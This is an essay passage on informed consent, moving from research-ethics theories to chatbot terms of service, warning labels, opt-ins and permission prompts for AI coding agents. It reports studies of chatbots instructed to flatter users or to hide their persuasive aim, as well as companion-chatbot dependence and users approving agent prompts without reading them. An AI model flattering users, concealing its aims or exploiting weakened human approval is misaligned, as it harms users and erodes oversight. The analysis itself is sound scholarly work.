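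In their 2021 paper, Millum and Bromwich argue that a person seeking consent must disclose a fact when she knows it, has reason to think it is relevant to the other person's decision, and judges that he would reasonably expect to hear it. She must also put it in words he can understand. If a researcher describes the risks in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish, she controls what he learns just as much as if she had said nothing.

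The participant needs to understand much less. He must know that he is being asked for consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is being asked to permit. Without this knowledge, he is not consenting. A patient who says yes because he mishears a request to draw his blood as a question about the traffic has not consented to the blood draw. But people can permit an act without knowing its purpose or risks, as when someone lends a friend a car without asking why.

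Miguel's consent is therefore valid if he knew that he was permitting injections of an experimental vaccine. Lena's is invalid if knowing the true risk of a headache would have changed her mind. If she would have agreed anyway, the form misled her but did not determine her decision.

The drug example establishes somewhat less than Bromwich and Millum think. The participant presumably believes that the researcher has told him about every important risk she knows of. This belief is true in the first version and false in the second, so his understanding of his situation differs between them. A defender of the standard view could say that his false belief invalidates his consent. Bromwich and Millum could answer that the false belief matters only because the researcher caused it. But the example shows at most that a person can give valid consent without understanding risks that nobody knows about.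 It leaves open whether a person must understand the serious risks that others do know about.

Millum and Bromwich accept that a doctor can do wrong even when consent is valid. They imagine Billy, who is about to join a phase 1 trial of a brain implant for epilepsy. He stared out of the window during the explanation and barely skimmed the form, but he realizes that surgeons will open his skull and put something in his brain. They think it would be wrong to enroll him, even though his consent is valid if the disclosure was clear. Researchers plausibly have a professional duty to help people decide well, which is more demanding when more is at stake, so they should sometimes test what participants understand. In practice, this duty restores much of the protection that the minimal account of understanding seemed to remove.

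### When nobody has hidden anything

In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, Dougherty (2020) describes a case in which nobody withholds information, yet a person understands too little for her consent to be valid. A shell has trapped a refugee in a damaged shelter. A medic could move her at once, with a 50% risk of paralyzing her. He could wait for engineers to free her safely, with a 10% chance that the shelter will collapse and kill her first. Or he could prop up the shelter in a way that would crush her foot. They share no language, and the medic's gestures convey only that he could move her. She gives a thumbs-up.

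The refugee knows that she is agreeing and what she is agreeing to, so she meets Millum and Bromwich's conditions for understanding. The medic has told her as much as he can. But Dougherty argues that the medic cannot justify moving her by her thumbs-up, because she does not know about the risk of paralysis or that there are other options. The medic must instead do whatever is best for her, as he would if she were unconscious. A refusal would have carried more weight, since Dougherty thinks a person needs to know less to refuse than to consent.

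Dougherty therefore sets two main conditions for valid consent. Consent is invalid if a person gives it because the other party failed to disclose something he had a duty to disclose to help her decide. It is also invalid if she is in too poor a position to choose, even if nobody could have improved her position. To be in a good enough position, she must understand the major risks and benefits and know about the alternatives, but she need not understand every minor side effect.

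People can take responsibility for some of their ignorance. Most of us tick a box saying we have read terms that we have not, and Dougherty thinks we cannot complain about the resulting ignorance if the terms were of reasonable length. A person who tries and fails to understand something can sometimes accept the risk of not understanding it. But a novice diver who does not know about water pressure seems unable to accept the risks it brings. Dougherty replies that she can know that some bad outcomes exist, and roughly how likely and serious they are, without understanding what they are. That may be enough for her to accept the risks.

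On this account, a patient who told his doctor, "I know this could seriously harm me, but spare me the details", could give valid consent. Miguel probably does not give valid consent, because he has not understood that there is a serious risk. Once his doctor hears his answer, she has good reason to explain the risk again before the next injection. Lena's consent is invalid if the misleading form led her to agree.

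Dougherty also differs from Bromwich and Millum over carelessness. A professor who writes a sloppy course description may influence which students enroll without controlling or defrauding them, but the students can still complain that she improperly affected their choice. Similarly, Lena's consent could be invalid even if whoever wrote her form was careless rather than dishonest.

Millum and Bromwich could reply, as they do about Billy, that the refugee's consent is valid but the medic has a further duty of care. They would then agree with Dougherty that the medic may not rely on the thumbs-up alone. But Dougherty's explanation seems better because it does not depend on the medic's profession. A passing stranger could not use the thumbs-up to justify risking the refugee's spine either.

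### Going ahead on defective consent

Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer dispute claim 4, that going ahead without valid consent wrongs the person. In an example of theirs that Millum and Bromwich discuss, a man asks to borrow a woman's lawn blower. She thinks he said "lawn mower" and agrees, although she would have refused to lend the blower. Miller and Wertheimer think the important question is whether he is justified in taking the blower, and that it makes little difference whether we say she consented to lend it. In their view, he is justified if he asked clearly and had no reason to suspect a mistake.

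Millum and Bromwich accept that the borrower may go ahead, but they think the validity of the lender's consent still matters. Suppose he had asked to keep the blower. On discovering the mistake, she would have grounds to ask for it back if her consent had been invalid, but not if it had been valid. The borrower may instead wrong her but have an excuse. Dougherty suggests that a doctor may wrong a patient by treating him if he agreed because someone threatened him before he reached the hospital, even if the doctor knows nothing of the threat. If the borrower's case is similar, Claim 4 would stand, but many of the researchers who relied on defective consent would not be to blame.

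In their 2011 paper, *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, Miller and Wertheimer go further and make fairness the test of validity. *Informed Consent, Fair Transaction, and Fond Remembrance*, a tribute to Wertheimer from the research-ethics association PRIM&R, describes two trials they compare. One randomly assigns patients with depression to one of two standard treatments with similar risks and benefits. Some patients believe, despite a clear explanation, that the doctor will choose the better treatment for them. Miller and Wertheimer think it would be disrespectful to reject these patients' consent, since they want to join and have nothing to lose by it. The other trial compares an experimental drug with a placebo. A patient who makes the same mistake there doesn't realize she might go without active treatment, so her consent is invalid.

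Fairness also limits what participants can demand of researchers. Rigorous tests of understanding would be an unreasonable burden in a low-risk study but not in a dangerous one. *Can Informed Consent Be Adapted to Risk?* (Bromwich and Rid, 2015) reports that a growing number of research ethicists want to adapt consent to the level of risk. On this approach, Miguel's doctor should have asked him about the risks before the first injection. A phase 1 trial that will probably not help him is serious enough to justify a short test, which would have revealed his mistake. If he had made the same mistake about a routine blood test, the doctor could have gone ahead. Lena's researchers did not treat her fairly, since she did everything they could have asked of her and still ended up with a false belief.

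The director of PRIM&R is not convinced that the level of risk should determine how much a person must understand, arguing that respect requires researchers to care whether people know they are in research, even when the risk is slight. Jansen suggests that a researcher should not enroll a volunteer who has had a fair opportunity to learn about a trial if he knows she does not want to learn about it. If so, a fair opportunity to learn is not enough for valid consent to research. Jansen thinks it may be enough in ordinary medical care, and argues that research needs a different model of consent.

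The fair-transaction view accounts well for honest mistakes, and it weakens the inference from poor quiz scores to widespread wrongdoing. It does less to excuse organizations that know their disclosures fail to inform people. The borrower did nothing wrong because he had no reason to suspect a misunderstanding. If he had asked a thousand people for their lawn blowers and knew that half of them had heard "lawn mower", he would have to check that the next person had understood before taking a blower.

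### What Ana understands and what the company knows

Ana accepted her companion chatbot's terms, dismissed a warning about dependence, and later turned on a mode with fewer safety interruptions. It is unclear whether she knew she was accepting a risk when she agreed to the terms. The phrase "at your sole risk" does not specify any danger, so on the standard view she did not validly consent to the risk of dependence. Dougherty would probably agree unless Ana already had a rough idea of that risk.

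Ana may not meet even Millum and Bromwich's minimal requirement, which looks easier to meet because a person can permit an act without knowing its risks. Under the phrase, she would be agreeing to bear losses, if anything, rather than permitting an act. She would have to understand at least that much, and she may have thought the button just opened the app.

If the user read the warning, she knew that a danger existed but not how large it was. Nobody could have given her a reliable figure, but the company could have told her that none existed. If she closed the warning unread, she may be responsible for missing the details, but it is harder to say that she accepted a serious risk she had never noticed.

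When she turned on the mode, she knew she was permitting something, but she and the company may have understood it differently. Millum and Bromwich discuss Vincent, a patient who agrees to "a needle" for a muscle biopsy while picturing an ordinary hypodermic. The doctor uses a much larger needle. They argue that Vincent has permitted only what both he and the doctor took the word to cover. His consent therefore includes the large needle if he understood the doctor to mean any medical needle, even if the size surprises him, but not if he understood the doctor to mean a hypodermic.

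Suppose the only interruptions Ana has seen are suggestions to take a break, and she thinks the setting reduces those. The company also uses it to hide a crisis line's phone number. By the same reasoning, she has permitted only fewer suggestions to take a break. The company could prevent this misunderstanding by listing the messages the setting affects.

The company may also have withheld what it knows. Suppose its records show that people who turn on the mode talk to the chatbot for longer and report seeing less of their friends. Ana would want to know this, and could reasonably expect a setting about safety to mention it. If the company leaves it out, and she would have kept the interruptions had she known, her consent to the change is invalid on both Millum and Bromwich's account and Dougherty's. Disclosing it deep in the terms might not make her consent valid. Millum and Bromwich argue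 that people who seek consent risk invalidating it if they keep using methods they know do not inform people when better ones are available.

A company may be unaware of a risk because it has never looked for it. Millum and Bromwich hold that a researcher who is negligently ignorant of a risk fails in a professional duty but does not commit fraudulent disclosure, because she cannot use information she does not have to control a decision. If the same applies to companies, one that avoids studying its users could keep their consent valid by staying ignorant. Dougherty's duty to disclose extends to what the party receiving consent can reasonably be expected to know, which is a better rule for a company that holds the records and could easily check them.

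Ana also has less protection than a trial participant if her consent is valid but ill-informed. Billy's researchers have a professional duty to help him decide well, but a software company may have no such duty to her. Sreenivasan's argument depends on a reliable, independent judgment that taking part is in the person's interest, and nobody has made that judgment about Ana and the chatbot.

Fairness may therefore be the most useful test, since it depends on what is at stake and how burdensome a check would be. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes can reasonably click through a consent screen without a quiz. Ana talks to her companion regularly and is about to reduce its safety messages, so the company could add one question to the settings page asking her what will change.

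## Whether accepting terms of service is consent to risk

Ana accepted her companion chatbot's terms of service before using the product, and probably without reading them. A company that treats her click as acceptance of risk has to explain how she could agree to something she hadn't read. It might say that she could have read the terms, or that people can agree to standard terms as a whole without knowing what is in them.

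### How few people read the terms

Surveys about whether people read terms of service are unreliable because people may not admit, or remember, what they skipped. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) used the browsing records of 45,091 American households to follow shoppers on the websites of 66 software companies in January 2007. The companies posted their license agreements online but did not make buyers open them. Visitors to companies that sold software opened the agreement in 55 of 120,545 visits, or about 0.05%. Among shoppers who reached the checkout, 6 of 3,534 opened it, or 0.17%. The typical reader spent 29 seconds on a text that would have taken eight to ten minutes to read. A 2014 version of the study, which covered 90 companies, again found one or two readers per thousand shoppers.

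Unlike these shoppers, Ana had to accept her terms before she could continue, but putting a contract in front of people seems to make little difference. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network, and showed all of them its terms. The terms would have taken about 16 minutes to read, but students spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and half spent 14 seconds or less. 93% agreed to the terms, and 98% missed clauses under which NameDrop would share their data with the National Security Agency and their employers, and take their first-born child as payment.

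In *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (2022), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 or over, and 83.4% accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney or another "redundant organ". They thought they were helping to evaluate a website before its launch, so they had less reason to read the terms than someone joining a real network. But the software shoppers hardly read the terms even though they were about to spend their own money.

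Recent studies of AI products examine the wording of the terms rather than whether users read them. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) treats it as well known that users don't read chatbot terms and says they probably miss the updates too. This is a reasonable assumption, since chatbot users have no obvious reason to read more of the terms than software buyers do.

Skipping the terms is usually sensible. McDonald and Cranor's *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* estimated in 2008 that a popular website's privacy policy took about ten minutes to read. ABA Journal's *Want to Actually Read Online Privacy Policies?* reports that the average American visited 1,462 websites a year and would have needed 244 hours to read each one's policy once. That is 40 minutes a day, not counting terms of service.

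### What OpenAI asks its users to accept

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to people who use ChatGPT outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. They incorporate the company's *Service terms* (2026), which it updated in November. The first document has about 3,300 words and the second about 2,800, so a user reading at 238 words a minute, a typical speed for an adult, would need about 26 minutes to read both. She would then have to read the usage policies, which she also agrees to follow.

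| Subject | What the user accepts |
|---|---|
| Risk | She uses any output at her "sole risk", and OpenAI does not promise that the service will be accurate or free of errors |
| Reliance | She will check output before using it, and will not treat it as her only source of facts or as a substitute for professional advice |
| Health | OpenAI does not intend the services for diagnosing or treating any condition |
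| Agents | She must supervise agents that act for her, and is responsible for what they do and buy |
| Connected apps | She uses them at her own risk, and should first read each app's terms and privacy policy |
| Damages | OpenAI will not pay for indirect losses, and will pay at most $100 or what she paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater |
| Disputes | She will take most disputes to a private arbitrator unless she opts out within 30 days, and gives up jury trials and class actions |

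The limits on damages apply only as far as the law allows. Where they apply, someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240, and someone using the free version at most $100, even if a wrong answer had put them in the hospital.

Neither document describes how a user might get hurt, although someone who spent the full 26 minutes reading would learn a good deal about who pays for an injury. Both warn that output may be inaccurate or offensive, but they don't mention emotional dependence or any other injury. The closest they come is a clause that lets OpenAI suspend an account if its use could harm the company, its users or anyone else.

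The clauses on reliance also do not fit well with how people use the product. OpenAI's usage policies, as reworded in October 2025, forbid using ChatGPT for tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reports that ChatGPT still gave legal advice when users asked for it, and that the head of OpenAI's health team called it a great resource for understanding legal and health information. Under terms like these, the man who asks a chatbot whether he can take a cold remedy with his blood-pressure tablets has promised not to rely solely on an answer that the product readily gives him. Millum and Bromwich argue that consent covers only what both parties take it to cover, and he and the company probably do not share an understanding that he will check every answer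 with a doctor.

### The moral case for standard terms

Standard terms still have a serious defense. Ana could have read them, and an adult who agrees to a document without reading it takes some responsibility for what it contains. She could also have refused them or stopped using the product at any time. A company with hundreds of millions of users cannot negotiate with each of them. Ana also benefits from the arrangement, because a company that had to pay for every loss that followed a wrong answer might charge more or withdraw the free version. It can seem unfair for her to accept the low price and then reject the terms that helped make it possible.

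A user could read any one contract, but not all the contracts she meets in a year. Dougherty holds that people who tick the box without reading cannot complain about their ignorance if the terms were of reasonable length. This seems right for a page or two, but less convincing for 6,100 words. The company's design choices also matter. Obar argues that service providers share the blame for unread policies. Many of them place an attractive "join" button next to a small link to the terms, which makes it easiest to skip the text.

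A more basic problem is that, if Ana's terms resemble OpenAI's, reading them would not have told her that people become dependent on companion chatbots. She may be responsible for not knowing about the arbitration clause, but her failure to read the terms can hardly make her responsible for not knowing about a risk they left out.

Ana's freedom to leave has limits too. It protects her from future harm once she notices a problem, but it doesn't compensate her for past harm. It also gives her little power over the terms unless another company offers better ones. The savings from standard contracts are a good reason to have them, but they don't show that Ana chose any particular clause.

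### Blanket assent

Karl Llewellyn, an American legal scholar who led the drafting of the Uniform Commercial Code, argued in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960) that a customer who signs a standard form specifically agrees only to the few terms she bargained over and to the general type of deal. She gives "blanket assent" to the other terms, provided they are not unreasonable or indecent and do not undercut the deal she thought she was making. Bakos and colleagues explain that American law similarly treats buyers as having given blanket assent to reasonable terms, whether or not they read them.

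This account explains why the people who joined NameDrop were not obliged to give up a kidney. It also matches what people expect when they subscribe to a chatbot. They assume there will be rules about billing, passwords and copying, and they accept those rules without caring about the details.

Blanket assent probably covers losses from minor errors. Most people know that chatbots make mistakes, and if a chatbot's recipe ruined a user's dinner, she would not expect the company to pay for another.

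Serious injury is a harder case. People do accept activities in which they will bear the cost of a broken leg, and a company that gives its product away cannot easily insure all its users. But someone who rents skis knows she could break a leg. That danger is part of the type of deal she is making, so she has accepted it specifically and does not need blanket assent to cover it. Someone who downloads a chatbot for companionship does not usually think that using it might injure her. A clause that makes her bear the loss, even if the company was careless, undercuts the deal as she understood it. Under Llewellyn's test, accepting the terms therefore does not seem to include accepting that risk.

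Blanket assent also involves less consent than its name suggests. The customer chooses to enter the deal, and a clause then counts if others judge it reasonable. That may be enough for a billing rule, where it matters little whether she personally chose it. But consent to a serious risk is supposed to show that she chose to take it, and other people's judgment that the clause was reasonable cannot show that.

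### Objections to relying on unread terms

In *Boilerplate* (2012), the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin argues that a person who accepts unread terms without knowing that they remove a right has not agreed to give it up, and that theories of blanket assent leave the idea of agreement with little meaning. She also objects on democratic grounds that legislatures and courts give people rights, such as the right to sue over careless injury, and a company that removes the same right from millions of customers in effect replaces public law with its own rules. This objection would still apply if every customer read the terms, because it concerns the effect on the legal system when a whole population signs away the same protection.

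Radin's argument about ignorance is persuasive for rights that matter a great deal, but it goes too far if it applies to every clause, because people can sensibly leave minor details to someone else. A diner who orders the set menu, for example, agrees to eat what the cook chooses, within limits that exclude a dish the cook knows is likely to make her ill.

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider criticize the usual remedy, which is to make companies disclose more. They argue that people face far too many disclosures to read, and often could not use the information if they did. According to Bakos and colleagues, Ben-Shahar had already concluded in 2009 that rules meant to give customers a better opportunity to read are useless and perhaps dangerous. Florencia Marotta-Wurgler, who co-wrote the software study, reached a similar view from the evidence.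 She writes in NYU Law Magazine that making contracts more prominent did not significantly increase readership, and she calls disclosure in this setting "great in theory but a complete failure in practice".

The medical evidence is more encouraging, since rewritten consent forms raised scores in the experiment by Emanuel and colleagues. But those participants read the forms because researchers had asked them to. Hardly anyone reads terms of service attentively, so clearer writing would help few users.

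### Whether a few readers protect everyone else

Defenders of standard terms can accept that almost nobody reads them. In 1979, Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued that a minority of careful customers can protect the rest. If enough of them refuse bad terms and the company cannot tell who they are, it will do better by offering good terms to everyone. In the software license case *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned similarly that competition among sellers protects consumers better than judges who rewrite contracts.

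The argument depends on how many customers read the terms. Suppose a company earns a profit of *m* per customer under bad terms, good terms would reduce that profit by *c*, and a share *r* of potential customers would reject bad terms after reading them. The company earns *m* − *c* per potential customer with good terms and (1 − *r*)*m* with bad terms, so it earns less with good terms unless *r* is at least *c*/*m*.

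Bakos and colleagues estimate that offering good terms costs a software company roughly 20% of the program's price, based on what companies charged for a year of maintenance and support. Copying software costs almost nothing, so the profit on a $100 program is about $100 under bad terms and $80 under good ones. If customers who read bad terms don't buy, at least 20% of customers would have to read them for good terms to be as profitable. In the study 0.17% did, so bad terms would bring in about $99.83 per potential customer, and the company has no reason to improve them.

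A promise to compensate injured users might be much cheaper. Suppose one subscriber in a million suffers a serious injury each year and each injury costs $1 million. The promise would then cost $1 per subscriber a year. If the company earned $240 a year from each subscriber, about 0.4% would have to read the terms and leave over the missing promise before making it paid for itself. That is more than twice the share who read the terms in the software study, but not absurdly far from it. These figures are invented, and the answer depends on the real injury rate, which nobody knows.

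Customers also seem unlikely to learn about terms from other sources. Bakos and colleagues checked visits to 25 popular websites that discuss products and consumer rights, and found only three shoppers who had opened pages with information about license agreements. Reputation is more likely to protect customers, because a company that fears bad publicity may treat injured customers more generously than its contract requires. In an earlier study of 647 software licenses, Marotta-Wurgler found that nearly all were less favorable to buyers than the law's default rules. But not all of them were as unfavorable as the law allows, so something was restraining the sellers, even if it was not customers reading the terms.

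Despite competition, AI companies offer similar terms on risk. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, examined the terms that six services offered European consumers in November 2025: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat. None assured users of the service's accuracy or stability. All six made users responsible for the output, though users cannot see or control how the model produces it. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) reports that Anthropic, like its rival OpenAI, caps its liability at $100 or the amount the customer paid, whichever is greater.

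Similar terms do not prove that competition has failed, because companies that compete hard might all settle on the terms customers prefer. Comparing one company's terms across regions is more informative. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* offer consumers much the same product but omit the clause about using output at their sole risk. They also omit the $100 cap, which appears only in an addendum for business users. They commit OpenAI to "reasonable skill and care", let consumers sue in their local courts, and give those in the European Economic Area 14 days to withdraw. OpenAI has largely the same main competitors in Europe and the United States, but consumer law differs, so the law is a more likely explanation for the better terms than competition. American users might still prefer worse terms if they came with a lower price. But if a few careful readers were protecting American users, that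 protection has not extended to the sole-risk clause or the $100 cap.

### Terms of service beside a research consent form

People misunderstand both terms of service and research consent forms, so misunderstanding alone does not distinguish them. The two differ more in what the person asking for consent is trying to do.

A research consent form has to describe the study's procedures and foreseeable risks. Even the 21-page form that Emanuel and colleagues tested named the drug's most common side effect, although most readers missed it. OpenAI's terms cover every use of a general-purpose product, from recipes to agents that spend money, and no single document could describe all the dangers in detail. That is a fair excuse for leaving the dangers out, but it is also a reason not to treat accepting the terms as consent to them.

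The cancer patients in the Boston survey typically had several days to decide, and they could ask a doctor or nurse questions. A new chatbot user sees the terms when she wants to start, with nobody there to explain them. She could ask the chatbot, but under OpenAI's terms she should not rely on its answer as her only source.

The company also does not have to return to the subject later. Hine argues in *Informed Digital Consent for Use of AI Systems* that consent to an AI system should be a continuing exchange. If the effects on a user turn out worse than anyone could reasonably have predicted, the company should tell her and invite her to reconsider. The company could do this for Ana if its records suggested that she was becoming dependent. Accepting the terms once, weeks earlier, did not give her that chance to reconsider.

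Both documents allow a person to stop. A participant who leaves a trial keeps any legal claim she has against the researchers, but someone who closes her ChatGPT account is still bound by the arbitration clause, which covers claims "regardless of when the claim arose".

Research consent forms and AI terms of service differ most in whom they protect. US federal rules forbid researchers to use a consent form that makes participants give up legal rights or releases anyone from liability for negligence. Much of the text in the New Zealand forms that Benatar and colleagues studied concerned participants' rights. Research forms also protect institutions, which may help explain their length, but they are not allowed to do so by taking away participants' claims. Limiting what users can claim is one of the main purposes of AI terms. Brenda Leong, a lawyer who advises on AI, told Bloomberg Government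 that OpenAI means to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as it can. Some companies ask for even more. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* notes that Replit, which makes an AI coding tool, requires users to compensate it for any loss that results from their use of the platform. Users who accept that clause agree to protect the company from risks that it may understand far better than they do.

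## What warnings and opt-ins add

A company whose terms of service don't mention emotional dependence can still warn users about it, and can keep a riskier setting off until someone asks for it. A warning informs users and may also protect the company from a claim that it failed to warn, but it requires no response from them. A user can give permission by opting in, because the user asks for a particular change and the company then makes it.

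### Knowing without agreeing, and agreeing without knowing

Ana closed the message about dependence and kept talking to her companion. Even if she had read all of it, nothing on the screen indicated that continuing would count as agreement. Similarly, a swimmer who walks past a sign about strong currents can't later complain that she wasn't warned, but she hasn't agreed to let the lifeguards stop watching.

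Ana chose to turn on the mode with fewer safety interruptions. But if the settings page described the change without mentioning dependence, and she had closed the earlier warning unread, she didn't know what the interruptions protected her from. Dougherty's standard requires her to understand the major risks, so under that standard she would not have accepted the risk of becoming dependent.

The obvious fix is to put the warning next to the switch. How much that would help depends on how warnings affect readers.

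### What happens when people read a warning

The simplest warning is a label that tells people they are dealing with AI. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union has required chatbot providers to make sure users know this. In the week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. People who saw no label moved 12.6 points toward the policy on a 100-point scale, and people who saw a prominent AI label moved 13.1. The label added almost no information, since even without it, 98–99% said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot.

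A third group saw the same label on a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. This group moved only 6.3 points. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cannot tell which part of the card made the difference, and they warn that the effect may fade as people get used to such notices.

Labels on written messages have done no better than the plain chatbot label. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a message supporting a policy. The message was labeled as written by an AI model, labeled as written by a human expert, or left unlabeled. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but the message was about as persuasive in all three groups. Content may also still influence people who have been warned that it is false.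 In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky ran three experiments in which participants watched a faked video of someone confessing to a crime or a moral wrong. Most relied on the video when they judged the person's guilt, even after a warning that it was fake. Some who believed the warning did the same, though how the researchers framed the task may partly explain this.

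The experiment closest to Ana's situation concerns sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The chatbot was instructed to take their side. Some of them saw a banner above the chat throughout. One version said only that the chatbot was AI, and it had no detectable effect. Another added that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the strongest also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

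Both stronger banners made people trust the chatbot less and feel less inclined to use it again. But these participants felt just as understood and cared for as the others, were about as sure they had been in the right, and were no more willing to repair the conflict. Their certainty fell by less than 0.1 on the scale where 0.8 is a large effect, which could be due to chance. The confidence intervals extend to about 0.2, so a small benefit remains possible, and the paper's title is slightly stronger than its results support.

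The British card may have worked where the sycophancy banners mostly failed because it described what somebody was trying to do in that very conversation. Someone who reads "May agree with you even when you are wrong" can still think she is right this time, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept such a warning without applying it to themselves. The two experiments also measured different things, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the same holds for dependence, which neither experiment tested, Ana's warning was of the weaker kind, because it told her what happens to "people". If the company wrote some of the companion's messages to keep customers subscribing, a notice saying so would tell her something about her own conversations.

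Warnings about mistakes can also be less effective than seeing the mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an assistant that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation went along with a consistently wrong assistant 21% of the time and a consistently right one 67% of the time. Without that feedback, participants went along with the wrong assistant 48% of the time and the right one 38%. Someone who asks a chatbot about a will may never find out that the answer was wrong, so they have to rely more on the warning, and a general statement about possible errors seems poorly suited to that purpose.

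### Reminders that the companion is not human

New York requires companion platforms to tell users at least once every three hours that they are talking to a machine and that it has no human feelings, Higley reports in *Ask the expert* (2026). California passed a similar law in October 2025 that focuses more narrowly on minors.

The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that these reminders may fail or even do harm. People in relationships with chatbots already know that the chatbot isn't human, and many confide in it for that reason, because it will not judge them or gossip. Confiding tends to deepen attachment, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment it is meant to weaken. Laestadius says in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* that telling an isolated person that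 her one source of support isn't human may make her feel "even more alone". The two researchers fear that, in the worst case, someone might want to die in order to join the chatbot, a wish that a young person who died by suicide expressed in a final message.

This is an opinion paper, and some of its claims are better supported than others. Other evidence backs the claim that people can know a chatbot doesn't care about them and open up to it anyway. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 American users who had felt a chatbot showed empathy. Most thought it could not care about them as a person would, yet they told it highly sensitive things because it seemed to understand them and was useful. The claim that reminders cause distress is plausible, but it rests on reports of users' mixed feelings and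 a few terrible cases, not on any trial of the reminders.

One experiment suggests that an AI label can reduce closeness when people would otherwise believe they were talking to a person. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had students exchange personal answers with a partner they had never met. Students who believed the partner was an AI still felt some closeness, but they felt less close and wrote shorter replies than those who believed it was a person. Ana, however, downloaded a companion chatbot and already knows that it is one, so a reminder every three hours would tell her nothing new and give her another box to close.

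### Prompts that people stop reading

Repetition makes requests less effective, as it does reminders. People pay less attention to a message the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. AI agents make this worse because they may ask for permission before each command they run or file they change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which users keep clicking "approve" but stop looking closely at what they are approving.

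Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone shows little about how carefully they review them. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a developer who studies every prompt and refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9% of them, and a developer who never looks will approve 100%. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they don't agree to everything, though people also reject plans simply as a matter of taste.

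To test whether people read the prompts they approve, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, although the people who got through that many may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

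Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it was explaining why an automated check would replace most of these prompts by default. The check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment, with none of their own projects at risk. Real users are probably more careful, but they would have to be far more careful for their approvals to count as real permission.

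Reviewers of finished code show a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents, done by 400 repeat reviewers. Their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience, while the effort they put into comments on particular lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not growing more lenient overall. Some may have correctly learned that they could trust the agents' work.

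Even users who read a prompt carefully may not be able to tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The prompt looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) adds that when a prompt shows only the raw command, people without technical training usually have no way to judge it.

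Many people who face hundreds of permission prompts switch them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness rather than a settled preference, so switching off prompts may not be a considered choice either. Writing the rules in advance may not solve this, because, as *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes, a permission set beforehand may not fit the situation in which the agent later uses it.

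If the agent that paid the forged invoice had asked the shop owner before every payment, and she had already approved forty genuine invoices that week, her click on the forged one would be poor evidence that she had considered it. If it had instead asked her only about once a month, and had told her this time that the supplier's bank details had changed, she would have had a real decision to make.

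### What makes an opt-in count

Data protection law sets detailed requirements for consent. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. A written request for consent must be clearly distinguishable from other matters, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

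The Court of Justice of the European Union applied these ideas in its 2019 *Planet49* ruling. Planet49 ran an online lottery whose entry page had a pre-ticked box accepting cookies that tracked users for advertising. The court held that leaving the box ticked was not consent, because nobody could tell whether the user had noticed it. It also held that users did not agree to the cookies by pressing the button to enter the lottery, because consent to one thing cannot be inferred from doing another.

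Illinois's 2025 law on AI in therapy is even stricter about what counts as consent. A licensed therapist must get a client's consent before using AI to support sessions that the therapist records or transcribes. The consent must be explicit, specific, revocable and in writing, which can be electronic. Accepting general terms of use that mix a description of the AI with unrelated information does not count as consent. Neither does hovering over, muting, pausing or closing a piece of digital content, or any agreement obtained by deception.

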